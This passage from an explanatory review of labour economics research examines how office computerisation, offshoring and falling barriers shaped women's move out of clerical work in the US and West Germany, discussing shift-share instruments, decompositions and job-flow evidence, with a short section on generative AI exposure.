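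They then compared local labour markets. To avoid mistaking a local boom for an effect of software, they predicted each area's use of office technology from national trends and the area's earlier mix of jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in technology use, a typical difference between areas, reduced employment in office support by about one percentage point and raised the share of graduates among the remaining office workers by 2.5 points.

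The employed share of the population nevertheless rose by about 1 percentage point overall and 1.2 points among women. All of the gain went to women with college degrees, and women without degrees had the largest wage losses. Office software could therefore reduce clerical work while increasing women's employment, though the women who gained were often not those who might once have been clerks.

Dillender and Forsythe used wages to judge which effect of the software was stronger. Clerks' pay should rise relative to other workers' if the software mainly helps them do more, and fall if it mainly takes over their tasks. Graduates in office jobs earned over 3 percent more where technology use was one standard deviation higher. Office workers without degrees saw no clear change in pay, while workers outside office support earned less. Dillender and Forsythe conclude that the helping effect was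 stronger. But employers who adopt software also become choosier about whom they hire, so some of the higher pay may reflect abler graduates rather than productivity gains from the software.

### Women's tasks in West Germany and the United States

Unlike these studies of advertisements, *Explaining Women's Success* (Sandra Black and Alexandra Spitz-Oener, 2010) could compare what women and men did at work, because it used West German surveys from the late 1970s to the late 1990s in which workers reported their own tasks. As Chuan and Zhang note in their review of the evidence, women's routine work declined strongly, while men's hardly declined. Women also gained more analytic and interactive work than men did.

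According to *Eight Decades of Changes in Occupational Tasks* (Nedelkoska, Gadgin Matha and colleagues, 2021), the German results suggest that computers raised demand for non-routine cognitive work within occupations, more so for women. Black and Spitz-Oener also linked these changes to a narrowing gender wage gap. The study leaves a large gap in the evidence on the clerical decline, because surveys of people at work can show that a secretary's day changed but not what happened to the typists who left employment.

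Nedelkoska and colleagues studied the United States by converting government job descriptions from 1939 onwards into comparable measures for 585 groups of occupations. Most of the change in tasks across the economy happened within occupations, as in the newspaper advertisements. The difference between women and men, however, came mainly from women moving into occupations with a lot of analytic and interactive work. Many secretaries, or the generations of women after them, went into other occupations.

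In the same study, women's employment in the occupations that adopted computers grew by more than the whole rise in women's employment since the 1970s. This is a reason for caution, because the estimate may include the effects of other changes in those occupations. For example, medicine and management became more open to women in the same years that they became computerized, so a comparison of occupations can easily attribute the effects of both changes to computers.

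### Exposure is not adoption

Much of the evidence on automation uses scores such as RTI, which ranks jobs by how much of their work follows rules, rather than advertisements or surveys of computer use. Cortés and colleagues take their task scores from the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Because these scores describe work before the personal computer, computers cannot have influenced them, but the scores also cannot show whether an employer ever bought a computer.

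Secretaries had the same 1977 task scores in 1984 and 1989, although the share of them using computers rose by 31 percentage points in between. Microsoft released Word in 1983, but the 2018 paper by Atalay and colleagues dates its spread in job advertisements from 1993. The average gap across the technologies in that paper was eight years, so measuring a technology's effects from the date of its invention will start too early.

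Two offices with equally routine work can adopt computers at different times because one has younger staff or a larger budget. A job can also score high for routine work but shrink for another reason, such as a firm moving its billing department abroad. If places with high scores lose clerical jobs, automation is a reasonable explanation, but the argument is stronger with evidence that offices there adopted computers.

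Data on computer adoption are also incomplete. Autor and colleagues used a survey question about whether people worked directly with a computer, which excluded electronic cash registers and handheld devices. The results would include a secretary who had just received a word processor, but not a typist who had lost a job because of one. Because adoption data cover the workers who remain, they tend to show the benefits of technology more than the job losses.

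Exposure scores also differ from one another. RTI describes the tasks in a job, while *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, predicted which jobs machines would be able to do. Frey and Osborne had machine-learning experts judge whether future machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The model's predictions were based on obstacles to automation, such as a need for originality, persuasion or delicate handwork. Their best-known result was that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation over the following decades.

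Secretaries have both a high RTI and a 96 percent probability of automation in Frey and Osborne's list, but the two measures differ on manual work. Truck driving has a low RTI because the formula subtracts its large manual score. Frey and Osborne gave drivers of heavy trucks a 79 percent probability because the experts had self-driving vehicles in mind. They gave waiters and waitresses, whose work is also largely manual and done in person, 94 percent.

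A woman who left typing for waitressing would have moved to a safer job according to RTI, but to an almost equally risky one according to Frey and Osborne. RTI is the better guide for 1994 to 2016 because it describes what computers could do at the time. The Frey and Osborne probabilities are forecasts, so a high probability does not show that automation had already reduced employment in a job. The claim that women moved to safer work therefore has reasonable support if it means safer from the office computers of the period, but only weak support if it means safer from later automation.

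### Generative AI and clerical work

Generative AI can do some of the tasks that secretaries took on when typing disappeared, such as drafting letters and summarising documents. Clerical occupations rank highest in the ILO's 2025 index of exposure to the technology. In high-income countries, the most exposed category contains 9.6 percent of women's jobs and 3.5 percent of men's. Evidence on actual employment is narrower. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records up to mid-2025 and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, including customer service and software development. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. The decline of earlier routine jobs also showed up first as fewer young people entering them.

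Cortés and colleagues found that women who moved out of routine work were more likely than men to reach professional and technical jobs, while men more often went into transport and construction. That outcome depended on skilled office work that computers could not do. Generative AI would probably be harder on men if it affected jobs as computerization did, but it can do part of that skilled work. In a Brookings Institution study, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) identified about 6.1 million American workers who were highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to find other work if they lost their jobs, often because they were older or had little saved. Most were in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86 percent were women.

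## What differences between US local labour markets reveal

If automation moved women out of clerical jobs, women should have left them faster in the parts of the United States that depended most on routine work. Cortés and colleagues tested this with census data from 1980 to 2017. Boston University's page on Patricia Cortés lists their study, first released as a discussion paper, as in press at the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

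*Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties linked by commuting. It measures each zone's exposure to automation by its routine employment share, the percentage of workers in the most routine-intensive third of occupations. In 1980 this share averaged about a third and ranged from roughly 20 to 40 percent. The zones with high shares were a mix of factory areas, many around the Great Lakes and in the Southeast, and large office cities such as New York, Chicago and Dallas. Earlier work by Autor and Dorn found that zones with more routine work also adopted computers faster.

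For each decade, Cortés and colleagues calculated how the share of all women aged 25 to 64 changed in five groups of occupations and in a sixth group of people without work. They did the same for men. Their main sample contains only people living in the state where they were born, so that the results reflect what local people did and not who moved in. They then estimated an equation of this form for each group:

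change in share = β × routine employment share at the start of the decade + controls + state effect + decade effect + error

β is how much more the share changed, in percentage points, for each extra point of routine employment. Because of the state effect, the equation mostly compares zones within the same state. The decade effect removes changes that were the same everywhere.

### Why the study needs an instrument

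A zone's routine share in 1980 was not random, so zones with high shares may have differed in other ways that affected women's jobs. A city full of banks and insurance offices, for example, might also have had more universities or more employers willing to promote women, and women there might have left clerical work early even without computers. Similarly, if a local bank had hired hundreds of extra clerks in a temporary boom just before the 1980 census, clerical work would probably have shrunk when the boom ended. In a simple comparison, that fall would look like an effect of automation.

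An instrument is a third variable that shifts the routine share but has no other connection to later changes in women's jobs. Cortés and colleagues use one that Autor and Dorn developed, which predicts each zone's routine share from its industries in 1950, three decades before personal computers arrived:

predicted share = Σ (industry's share of the zone's workers in 1950) × (routine share of that industry's workers in other states in 1950)

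Suppose that nationally, half of insurance workers and a tenth of farm workers had routine jobs in 1950. A zone with 30 percent of its workers in insurance and 70 percent in farming would have a predicted share of routine jobs of 22 percent. With the proportions reversed, the predicted share would be 38 percent. A boom at a local bank would not change either prediction.

The estimation has two stages. The first measures how closely the predicted routine share matches the actual one, and the second relates changes in jobs only to the part of the routine share that the prediction captures. In a simplified, invented example, zones with a predicted share 10 points higher have an actual share 7 points higher, and women's clerical share falls by 1.6 points more there. Each extra point of routine share therefore adds about 0.23 points (1.6 divided by 7) to the fall.

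This works only if, after accounting for the controls, a zone's industries in 1950 influenced women's jobs after 1980 solely through routine work, which no test can fully confirm.

### What happened in more routine places

The table gives the estimates with controls. The last two columns apply them to two zones whose routine shares are 9 points apart, for example 28 and 37 percent.

| Share of people aged 25–64 who are in | Women, change per point of routine share | Men, change per point of routine share | Women, 9-point gap | Men, 9-point gap |
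|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical work | +0.320 | +0.177 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Clerical and retail work | −0.232 | −0.042 | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| Production and craft work | −0.159 | −0.399 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| Service work | −0.098 | −0.001 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Transport, construction, repair, mining and farming | −0.020 | +0.157 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| No job | +0.190 | +0.108 | +1.7 | +1.0 |

If each zone had 100,000 women of this age, after ten years the more routine one would have about 2,100 fewer women in clerical and retail work than if it had changed at the other zone's pace. It would also have about 2,900 more in professional and technical work and 1,700 more without a job. The share of women in professional and technical work grew by about 4.8 percentage points a decade in the average zone, so it was growing almost everywhere, and faster where there had been more routine work.

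A 9-point gap is a little wider than most. In 2021 slides on an earlier version of the study, Cortés and colleagues put the gap between the 20th and 80th percentile zones in 1980 at 7 points.

Men also moved out of routine jobs, mostly in factories, which fits automation better than it does falling barriers. For women, professional and technical jobs made up nearly two-thirds of the gains, and non-work made up the rest. For men, the gains were split among professional work, jobs such as driving and construction, and non-work.

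In the more routine zones, women's share of service jobs fell relative to other zones, whereas in the IMF comparison women moved towards service work. Automation may still have pushed some clerks into care or restaurant work, but on this evidence it doesn't explain why women's service employment grew. The results are harder to compare because this study groups shop workers with clerks, while the IMF groups them with service workers. If shop jobs held up better than office jobs, the estimate of −0.232 understates the decline among clerks.

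The clerical and retail estimate is fairly precise. Its 95 percent margin of error is about 0.09, so the true difference between the two zones in the example could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.9 points. The estimate also stays negative when the method changes. It is −0.271 without the instrument or controls and −0.265 when Cortés and colleagues include migrants, and it ranges from −0.16 to −0.32 across several other measures of routine work.

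The estimate for women without jobs is less secure. Without the controls, it falls from 0.190 to 0.086, which is barely distinguishable from zero. It falls to 0.061 when the exposure measure uses only women's own jobs. The difference between women and men on this outcome could also be due to chance.

### Why women moved into professional work more than men did

Differences in job quality appear to explain little of the gap between women's and men's responses. Among women's occupations, the more routine ones tended to have fewer union members, fewer graduates and lower pay, while these links were much weaker among men's. This could have given women more to gain from leaving, but when Cortés and colleagues adjusted for these differences across occupations, the gap hardly changed.

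They propose instead that computers raised the value of social skills in jobs that also require analysis, and that women have an advantage in those skills. In their model, routine work pays a wage set by the price of computers, as in the earlier model by Autor, Levy and Murnane. Skilled work pays more to people with better social skills but requires an education, which costs some people more than others. Women lose a fraction τ of their skilled pay to discrimination, norms and other barriers, and their average cost of education is μ times men's. Cheaper computers then move women more than men, with the largest gap in the most routine places, if

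((1 − τ) / μ) × women's average social skill > men's average social skill.

The paper's illustrative values are 1.1 for women's social skill, 1 for men's, 0.7 for μ and 0.2 for τ. The left side is then about 1.26, so women respond more. If τ were 0.4, it would be about 0.94 and men would respond more. In this model, women respond more to automation than men only once barriers have fallen far enough, so it makes little sense to ask how much of their greater response came from computers alone.

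The data fit the model's main prediction. For each extra point of routine share, employment in occupations that demand both high social and high mathematical skill rose by 0.204 points among women and 0.080 among men. This doesn't prove that social skills were the reason, because many of these occupations also require a degree, and college completion rose more in zones with a higher routine share, especially among women.

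Wages are a better way to separate the effect of automation from that of falling barriers. If women had entered skilled work only because employers stopped excluding them, the extra supply of workers should have held down wages in those jobs. Between 1980 and 2017, hourly pay in occupations that require both kinds of skill, relative to pay in those that require neither, grew about 7 percent more in zones where the predicted routine share was 9 points higher. Employment and relative pay rose together, which points to stronger demand from employers. Part of the rise in pay could still reflect a change in who held these jobs.

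### Occupational segregation before and after computers

Men's and women's work became more alike because women left jobs that few men did and entered more mixed ones. Cortés and colleagues measured this with the occupational segregation index, the share of women (or men) who would have to change occupation for both sexes to be spread across occupations in the same proportions. They estimate that the index fell by about 1 percentage point more per decade in a zone at the 80th percentile of routine employment in 1980 than in one at the 20th. The average fall was 1.9 points.

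The 1 point is a gap between two zones, not an average effect, so it does not show that automation caused half of the fall. The study's earlier slides, from 2021, reported a larger gap of 1.5 points, but they used a somewhat different sample.

The index also allowed a placebo test. Computers could not have changed many jobs between 1950 and 1980, so any faster integration in routine zones during those years must have had another cause. Cortés and colleagues ran the same equations on the earlier period and found that, with controls, each extra point of routine share went with a rise of 0.163 points in segregation, compared with a fall of 0.127 points after 1980.

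They find this reassuring, and it does rule out the possibility that the later integration merely continued an old trend. But an ideal placebo test would have found no relationship. Routine zones were on a different path before computers arrived, perhaps because expanding offices were hiring so many female clerks. The estimates after 1980 understate the effect of automation if that path would have continued, but overstate it if the clerical boom was going to end anyway, since some of the later integration would then have been a return to normal. The placebo test also covers only segregation and the gender gap in college completion, so it gives no direct evidence on clerical employment.

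### Imports, offshoring and gender attitudes

Imports from China surged over much of the same period and also destroyed jobs in particular places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the two forces across the same 722 zones, mostly for 1990 to 2007. They measured a zone's trade exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in the industries where its people worked. Between 1991 and 2000, exposure rose by $2,330 per worker in Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, but by only $170 in New Orleans.

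Trade and technology affected different places. Once Autor, Dorn and Hanson weighted zones by population, the correlation between exposure to trade and exposure to technology was almost exactly zero. Import competition hit towns that made furniture, toys, clothing or shoes, whereas routine work was also common in cities with many offices.

A rise of $1,000 per worker in import exposure lowered the employed share of the working-age population by 0.7 percentage points over a decade. It reduced every kind of manufacturing employment, including managerial and professional jobs. Exposure to computers instead shifted people from routine occupations to others, and outside manufacturing the losses were mainly in clerical work. Women's move from clerical to professional jobs looks much more like the effect of computers, so import competition is a weak alternative explanation for it.

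Autor, Dorn and Hanson found no clear fall in total employment from technology, but this conflicts less than it seems to with the increase in non-work in the later study. After accounting for trade, they estimate an effect on people outside the labour force of 0.21 points per point of routine share, close to the 0.190 for women in the later study. Their standard error is 0.19, so they could not distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

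Offshoring is a more serious alternative to automation as an explanation for women's move out of clerical jobs. Bookkeeping and billing follow written rules, so a firm can either computerise them or send them abroad. Cortés and colleagues added measures of imports and of how easily local jobs could move abroad to their equations. The second measure depends on how much each occupation needs face-to-face contact or presence on site.

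They describe the results as similar, and the estimate for women's professional work rises from 0.320 to 0.408. But the estimate for women's clerical and retail work halves, from −0.232 to −0.115, and its margin of error now includes zero. In the example of the two zones, the extra decline shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. Imports probably aren't the reason, because greater import exposure went with slightly more clerical and retail work among women. Clerical and retail work fell most where jobs were easy to offshore.

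This could mean that offshoring caused part of the decline that the main estimate attributes to automation. But the offshoring measure covers jobs that could be offshored, whether or not they were, and many of these were also easy to automate, so it is hard to separate the two effects in a regression. The move into professional work is therefore a more robust result than the move out of clerical work, at least in this part of the study.

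Adding measures of attitudes to women's roles from a national survey changed the results little. The estimate for clerical and retail work stayed between −0.225 and −0.260. This is a weak test, because the survey was large enough to measure attitudes only for whole states, and the main equations already compare zones within a state. These data would not show whether employers in a city had become more willing to promote women than employers in the surrounding countryside.

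### The dispute over instruments of this kind

Economists call this type of variable a shift-share or Bartik instrument, because it combines local industry shares with national figures for each industry. Labour economists used it widely long before anyone had worked out exactly what assumptions it requires. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, argue that the validity of its usual form depends on the local shares. Here, the 1950 mix of industries must be unrelated to any other cause of later changes in women's jobs.

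That could fail if, for example, a zone with many insurance offices in 1950 attracted graduates for decades, and their daughters were the first to enter law and management. The controls and state effects remove such differences only if the controls capture them or they apply to a whole state.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also show that the estimate is a weighted sum of separate estimates, one for each industry's share. The weights, some of which can be negative, show which industries most affect the overall estimate. If most of the weight fell on banking and insurance, a critic could look for other changes in towns that depend on those industries. Cortés and colleagues do not discuss these weights in their 2023 paper, so a reader can't tell which industries drive their results.

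One reply is that the instrument can identify an effect even if local industry shares are related to other differences between towns, as long as its national part is close to random. *A practical guide to shift share instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) explains the method with the example of Chinese imports, where many industries faced sudden shocks of different sizes that may have hit them more or less at random. This defence suits trade studies better than automation studies. An industry's routine share in 1950 was a lasting feature of how it worked, not a shock, and insurance differed from farming in many other ways. So the automation estimates have to rely on the local shares being unrelated to other differences between towns that affect the outcome.

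A second criticism is that the study's margins of error may be too small. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed that ordinary margins of error can be too small because places with similar industries tend to experience the same unmeasured events, even when they are far apart. Hartford and Des Moines are both insurance cities, for instance, so a merger wave in insurance would affect both. Cortés and colleagues allow for links between zones in the same state, but not between zones in different states with similar industries. Their main clerical estimate would remain clearly different from zero even if its standard error doubled, but the estimate that adjusts for offshoring would not if its standard error were even slightly larger.

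De Chaisemartin and Lei (2021) raise a different problem, that the effect may vary from place to place. An extra point of routine work might have mattered more in a city with many hospitals and universities, where former or would-be clerks could find other work. Standard shift-share regressions can combine these different effects in misleading ways, so the two economists propose alternative estimators. Nobody appears to have applied these estimators to women's clerical work.

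### Why local estimates do not give a national total

Multiplying the clerical estimate by the average routine share probably overstates the total effect of automation. With an average share of 32 percent, the calculation gives a fall of about 7.5 points a decade, but the share of women aged 25 to 64 in clerical and retail work fell by only about 0.8 points a decade in the average zone. The actual fall was small partly because the group includes shop work and the base includes women without jobs, many of whom entered work in the 1980s. Still, automation could have caused a fall of 7.5 points only if other forces had created nearly as many clerical and retail jobs as it removed, which is hard to believe.

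The calculation fails because it compares real zones to an imaginary one with no routine work, when no actual zone had a share much below 20 percent. It also misses any effect computers had equally everywhere, because the decade effect removes it. But the local estimates might overstate national growth in professional jobs, because they include jobs that a city with much routine work gains at the expense of other places, for example when a bank concentrates its managers at headquarters.

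Cortés and colleagues measure their controls at the start of each decade to limit the risk that automation had changed them. Even so, ten years of computerisation could already have affected the size of the service sector by 1990.

Timing is a larger problem for explaining the IMF comparison, which runs from 1994 to 2016. A zone's industries in 1950 predict its routine work well in 1980 but poorly in 2010. For women, each percentage point of predicted routine share is associated with 0.73 points of actual share in 1980, 0.50 in 1990, 0.36 in 2000 and 0.26 in 2010. Each decade's weight in the final estimate depends roughly on the square of these numbers. If predicted shares vary about equally in every decade after adjustment for the controls, the 1980s receive around 54 percent of the weight and the years after 2010 only 7 percent.

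The main estimates are therefore largely evidence about the 1980s, before the first IMF survey. The 2021 slides used the routine share for women instead of the share for all workers, and with that measure the instrument had almost no predictive power from 2000 onwards. This may explain why Cortés and colleagues later based their main results on the share for all workers.

Automation may have affected offices more in the later years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that computers changed employment within manufacturing most in the 1980s and least in the 2000s, while their effect outside manufacturing grew each decade as firms computerised information processing. An average dominated by the 1980s could therefore understate automation's effect on clerical jobs between 1994 and 2016.

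### The clerical decline that routine work does not explain

Cortés and colleagues also compared occupations nationally. More routine occupations lost a larger share of women's employment between 1980 and 2017, but clerical occupations lost significantly more than their task scores predict, which limits how much automation can explain.

In the 2021 slides, clerical jobs account for much of the link between routine work and declines in occupations' shares of women's employment. Across 308 occupations, after adjusting for the proportion of workers in each who were women, Cortés and colleagues found that a one-unit higher routine task intensity (RTI) went with a 0.43-point larger fall in the occupation's share of women's employment. Without the 27 clerical occupations, the figure was 0.14 points. Among men, it was close to zero with or without them.

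Some relationship therefore remains when clerical jobs are excluded, which supports automation as a cause. But about two-thirds of the slope comes from clerical work. Secretaries and bookkeepers are so numerous that they pull the fitted line towards themselves, yet they still lie well below it. If two occupations differ by 2 units of RTI, the line fitted to all occupations predicts that the more routine one will lose about 0.9 points more of women's employment, while the line fitted without clerical jobs predicts only 0.3. Judged by how the rest of women's work responded to automation, an even larger part of the clerical decline needs another explanation.

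That explanation could still involve computers. RTI is a rough score and may understate how completely software could take over typing and filing. Offshoring could also account for some of the excess. If software was better at clerical work than the index implies, clerical jobs should have declined for workers of all ages and levels of schooling. If instead barriers to other careers were falling, the women best placed to enter those careers should have left clerical work first.

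## Which women left clerical work and where they went

The American women who became less likely to do clerical work were mostly under 50, with a high-school diploma or some college but no degree. As a group, they became more likely to work in care, cleaning and food service, and more likely to have no job, but they did not move up into professional work.

The main evidence comes from *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, in which Cortes and colleagues used the Current Population Survey to compare Americans aged 20 to 64 in 1979, 1989 and 2014. (The lead author, Guido Matias Cortes, is a different economist from Patricia Cortés, who co-wrote the study of local labour markets.) They sorted people into five groups:

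- professional work, which here includes managers and technicians
- routine cognitive work, meaning office and sales jobs
- routine manual work, such as production, construction, transport and repair
- non-routine manual work, meaning service jobs such as care, cleaning and food preparation
- no job

Unlike the IMF's shares, these are percentages of the whole population in this age range, including people without jobs.

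Routine cognitive work includes sales as well as clerical work, but office jobs account for most of its decline. Office and administrative support fell from 17.4 to 13.0 percent of American employment between 1990 and 2015, while sales fell from 11.2 to 10.2 percent (Tuzemen 2019, *Disappearing Routine Occupations and Declining Prime-Age Labor Force Participation*).

### Separating group size from propensity

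A job type can shrink because the groups that usually do it become smaller, or because people in those groups become less likely to do it. The share of the population in a job type is

share = Σ w × p,

where w is a group's share of the population, p is the percentage of that group who hold the job (its propensity), and the sum runs over all groups. The change between two dates then has three parts:

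change = Σ Δw × p₀ + Σ w₀ × Δp + Σ Δw × Δp

The zeros mark values at the first date, and Δ is the change since then. The first sum is the composition effect, the second is the propensity effect, and the third is an interaction between them.

In an invented example, 80 percent of women have no degree. Of these women, 30 percent are clerks, compared with 10 percent of graduates, so 26 percent of all women are clerks. Twenty years later, 60 percent of women have no degree, and 20 percent of them are clerks. The share among graduates is still 10 percent, so 16 percent of all women are now clerks.

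Composition accounts for 4 points of this 10-point fall, because 20 in every 100 women moved from a group with a clerical propensity of 30 percent to one with a propensity of 10 percent. The propensity effect is 8 points, because the chance of being a clerk fell by 10 points for the 80 percent of women who had no degree at the start. These effects add up to 12 points, but the interaction subtracts 2, because by the end only 60 percent of women were in the group whose propensity fell.

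Cortes and colleagues did the same calculation with 24 groups, defined by sex, three age bands and four levels of education. They measured the fall in routine cognitive work starting in 1989 because the share of the population doing it had risen from 17.3 percent in 1979 to 19.6 percent in 1989.

| Share of population aged 20–64 in | 1989 (%) | 2014 (%) | Change (points) | Composition | Propensity | Interaction |
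|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 24.7 | 28.2 | +3.5 | +6.3 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| Routine cognitive work | 19.6 | 16.1 | −3.5 | +0.3 | −3.9 | +0.2 |
| Routine manual work | 21.0 | 15.1 | −5.9 | −3.5 | −4.0 | +1.6 |
| Non-routine manual work | 9.6 | 12.3 | +2.7 | −1.7 | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| No job | 25.2 | 28.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +5.9 | −1.3 |

Women of a given age and education became less likely to do routine cognitive work, meaning office and sales jobs, and this accounts for more than the whole decline in its share. Changes in age and education alone would have raised that share slightly, probably because the least educated group shrank while the number of college graduates grew. People who had not finished high school were much less likely than average to do this work, while graduates were almost as likely as average. In data from the same survey for 1976 to 1989, which Cortes and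 colleagues published in their study of monthly job flows, people who had not finished high school made up 28 percent of adults but only 10 percent of routine cognitive workers. Graduates made up 16 percent of adults and 15 percent of these workers.

### The groups behind the fall

Four groups of women account for 62 percent of the propensity effect. In each group, the share doing routine cognitive work fell from about a third in 1989 to about a quarter in 2014.

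| Women | In routine cognitive work, 1989 (%) | In routine cognitive work, 2014 (%) | Change in professional work (points) | Change in routine manual work (points) | Change in non-routine manual work (points) | Change in no job (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma, aged 20–29 | 32.6 | 22.7 | −2.6 | −4.4 | +7.1 | +9.8 |
| High-school diploma, aged 30–49 | 32.7 | 23.8 | −2.1 | −3.3 | +6.3 | +8.0 |
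| Some college, aged 20–29 | 36.8 | 24.5 | −4.4 | −1.2 | +9.9 | +8.0 |
| Some college, aged 30–49 | 33.0 | 25.5 | −3.8 | −0.2 | +7.4 | +4.1 |

If the four groups are combined in their 1989 proportions, 9 fewer of every 100 such women did routine cognitive work in 2014, 3 fewer did professional work and 3 fewer did routine manual work. Seven more had service jobs and 8 more had no job. Women with only a high-school diploma more often ended up without work, and those with some college more often ended up in service jobs.

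Women as a whole accounted for about 77 percent of the propensity effect and men for 23 percent. Female graduates contributed only 6 percent. Young men with a high-school diploma became slightly more likely to do routine cognitive work, perhaps because factory jobs were disappearing faster. Their increase does not fit a simple account in which computers pushed everyone out of offices, although some of these men may have worked in sales rather than in offices.

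Part of the rise in women without jobs was probably temporary, because the comparison runs from near the end of a long boom to five years after a severe recession. According to Tuzemen, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who had jobs rose from 77.3 percent in 2015 to 79.6 percent in 2018, almost exactly its 1990 level. But the clerical jobs did not come back, as office work's share of employment kept falling over those three years.

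But the link between losing routine jobs and leaving the labour force also appears in comparisons between places, which a national recession cannot easily explain. Tuzemen compared commuting zones between 1990 and 2016, using a shift-share instrument. Labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell by 1.6 percentage points more in a zone with a large loss of routine jobs (at the 25th percentile of changes) than in one with a small loss (at the 75th). The effect was mainly on women and men without a bachelor's degree. Tuzemen attributes the loss of routine jobs to offshoring and Chinese imports as well as to technology, so this is evidence about the effects of losing routine jobs in general, not just through automation.

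It is harder to say whether the women who went into service work were worse off than if they had stayed in offices. Cortes (2019) reports in a later review, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, that men who stayed in routine jobs had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, even those who left for low-skilled manual jobs. That comparison covers only men, and a secretary who becomes a care assistant may not do as well as a machine operator who becomes a security guard.

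### Did clerks become professionals?

In the American decomposition, professional work grew because more people had degrees and, to a lesser extent, because the population was older. At a given age and level of education, people on average became less likely to do professional work. The decomposition therefore does not support the idea that, in the shift the IMF studies describe, women whose education stayed the same moved from clerical to professional jobs.

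The share of women in professional jobs can rise even as the chance of having one falls at each level of education. In the invented example, suppose that chance falls from 15 to 12 percent among women without degrees and from 70 to 68 percent among graduates. The professional share of all women still rises, from 26 to about 34 percent, because the proportion who are graduates doubles.

The move from clerical to professional work happened more between generations than within individual women's careers. A woman who left school at 18 and became a secretary in 1980 may have a daughter who took a degree and became an accountant. The decomposition treats this change as a composition effect, because the mother belongs to a group that shrank and the daughter to one that grew. A daughter who also left school at 18 was less likely than her mother to find office work, and more likely to be a care worker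 or to have no job.

The composition effect for routine cognitive work is also small only in total; among women it was large. The four groups in the table shrank from 25.8 to 19.6 percent of the population, and those with only a high-school diploma shrank by nearly half. If propensities had stayed at their 1989 levels, this decline would have lowered the share of the population in routine cognitive work by about 2.0 percentage points. The same women's falling propensities lowered it by 2.4 points. Growth in other groups that did office and sales work, including men, more than offset the composition effect among these women.

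Some of that shrinkage came from women passing 50, and some from rising education. The overall composition effect of +0.3 therefore does not show that education was unimportant for women. A decomposition of women's jobs alone could give a quite different answer, particularly if it used shares of employed women, as the IMF did.

### Women without degrees in 1989 and 2014

Comparing women without degrees in 1989 and 2014 is also difficult because the group changed. As more women finished university, those who did not were probably, on average, less academically able or from poorer families than their predecessors. Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that a change in propensity can come either from otherwise identical people behaving differently or from changes in characteristics that the survey doesn't record.

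A second invented example shows how much this could matter. Of 100 women without degrees, 30 are especially good at office work. Of those 30, 60 percent become clerks, compared with 20 percent of the other 70, which makes 32 clerks. In the next generation, 20 of the 30 go to university and none of them becomes a clerk. If the remaining women become clerks at the same rates as before, 20 of the 80 without degrees are clerks, or 25 percent.

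The measured propensity of women without degrees to do clerical work fell from 32 to 25 percent, about as much as in the real data, although nothing changed for the women who still had no degree. Education caused the entire fall in the number of clerks, from 32 to 20. But the decomposition would show a propensity effect of 7 points, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect of computers.

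Selection would also explain why women without degrees became less likely to hold professional jobs and more likely to have no job, since the women with the best prospects had left the group. It also affects women with some college, whose group grew slightly but probably lost its strongest students to full degrees and gained women who would once have stopped at high school.

Selection cannot be the whole explanation if the extra graduates kept doing office work. Moving women from one education group to another changes the total number of clerks only if their degrees lead them to different jobs, and the total fell. Graduates also became less likely to do routine cognitive work, whereas an influx of women who would otherwise have been clerks should have made them more likely to. Selection can therefore make an effect of education look like a change in propensity, but only to the extent that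 degrees took women out of office work.

The propensity effect is concentrated among women without degrees, whereas the barriers account predicts that the women with the best prospects elsewhere left first. Both could be true, because the women with the best prospects may have responded by getting degrees, which would have moved them into the group with degrees. The barriers account could then explain why they left clerical work, while computers explain the change among the remaining women.

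### What monthly job flows add

The decomposition compares two populations 25 years apart, so it can't show how people left clerical work. Cortes and colleagues studied this directly in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*. They used the Current Population Survey, which keeps households for four months at a time, to match the same people from one month to the next between 1976 and 2012. They then asked how many routine jobs would have survived if people had kept moving into and out of them at earlier rates.

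During the expansion of 1982–1990, an unemployed person whose last job was routine cognitive had a 15.8 percent chance each month of finding another such job. In 2009–2012 the chance was 7.9 percent. The equivalent rate for unemployed professionals fell much less, from 14.8 to 11.7 percent, so the weak economy explains only part of the drop. The decline in the routine cognitive rate was about 3.5 percentage points larger for women than for men.

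Entry from outside the labour force fell too, from 1.58 to 1.22 percent a month. Because about 30 percent of adults were outside the labour force, even a small change in this rate affects many jobs. Had the rate stayed at its 1980s level, about a third of the decline in routine cognitive work by the end of 2012 would not have happened. Moves from these jobs out of the labour force explain none of the decline over the whole period.

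If all these rates had stayed constant for people of the same age, sex, education, race and marital status, the decline would have been 48 percent smaller. Changes in the make-up of the population explain less than 7 percent of the decline, consistent with the decomposition. The sudden drop in hiring after 2009 is also hard to attribute to selection, because the education of the workforce changes slowly.

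Falling entry matters mainly for the years after 2007, however. Routine cognitive employment had already fallen from a peak of 18.2 percent of adults to 17.1 percent by early 2007, and changes in these rates explain almost none of that first decline. About two-thirds of the total fall came later. The flow evidence therefore leaves much of women's move out of clerical work in the 1990s and early 2000s unexplained.

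More clerks may have moved directly from one occupation to another, as when an employer promotes a secretary to office manager. A 1994 change in how the survey recorded occupations prevents a comparison of such moves with those of the 1980s. Before then, coders often assigned different occupations to the same job in consecutive months, which created job changes that never happened. The data are therefore weakest for the moves by which a working clerk would become a professional. The measurements are better from 2001 onwards, and changes in direct moves between occupations explain about 12 percent of the decline in all routine jobs by 2012.

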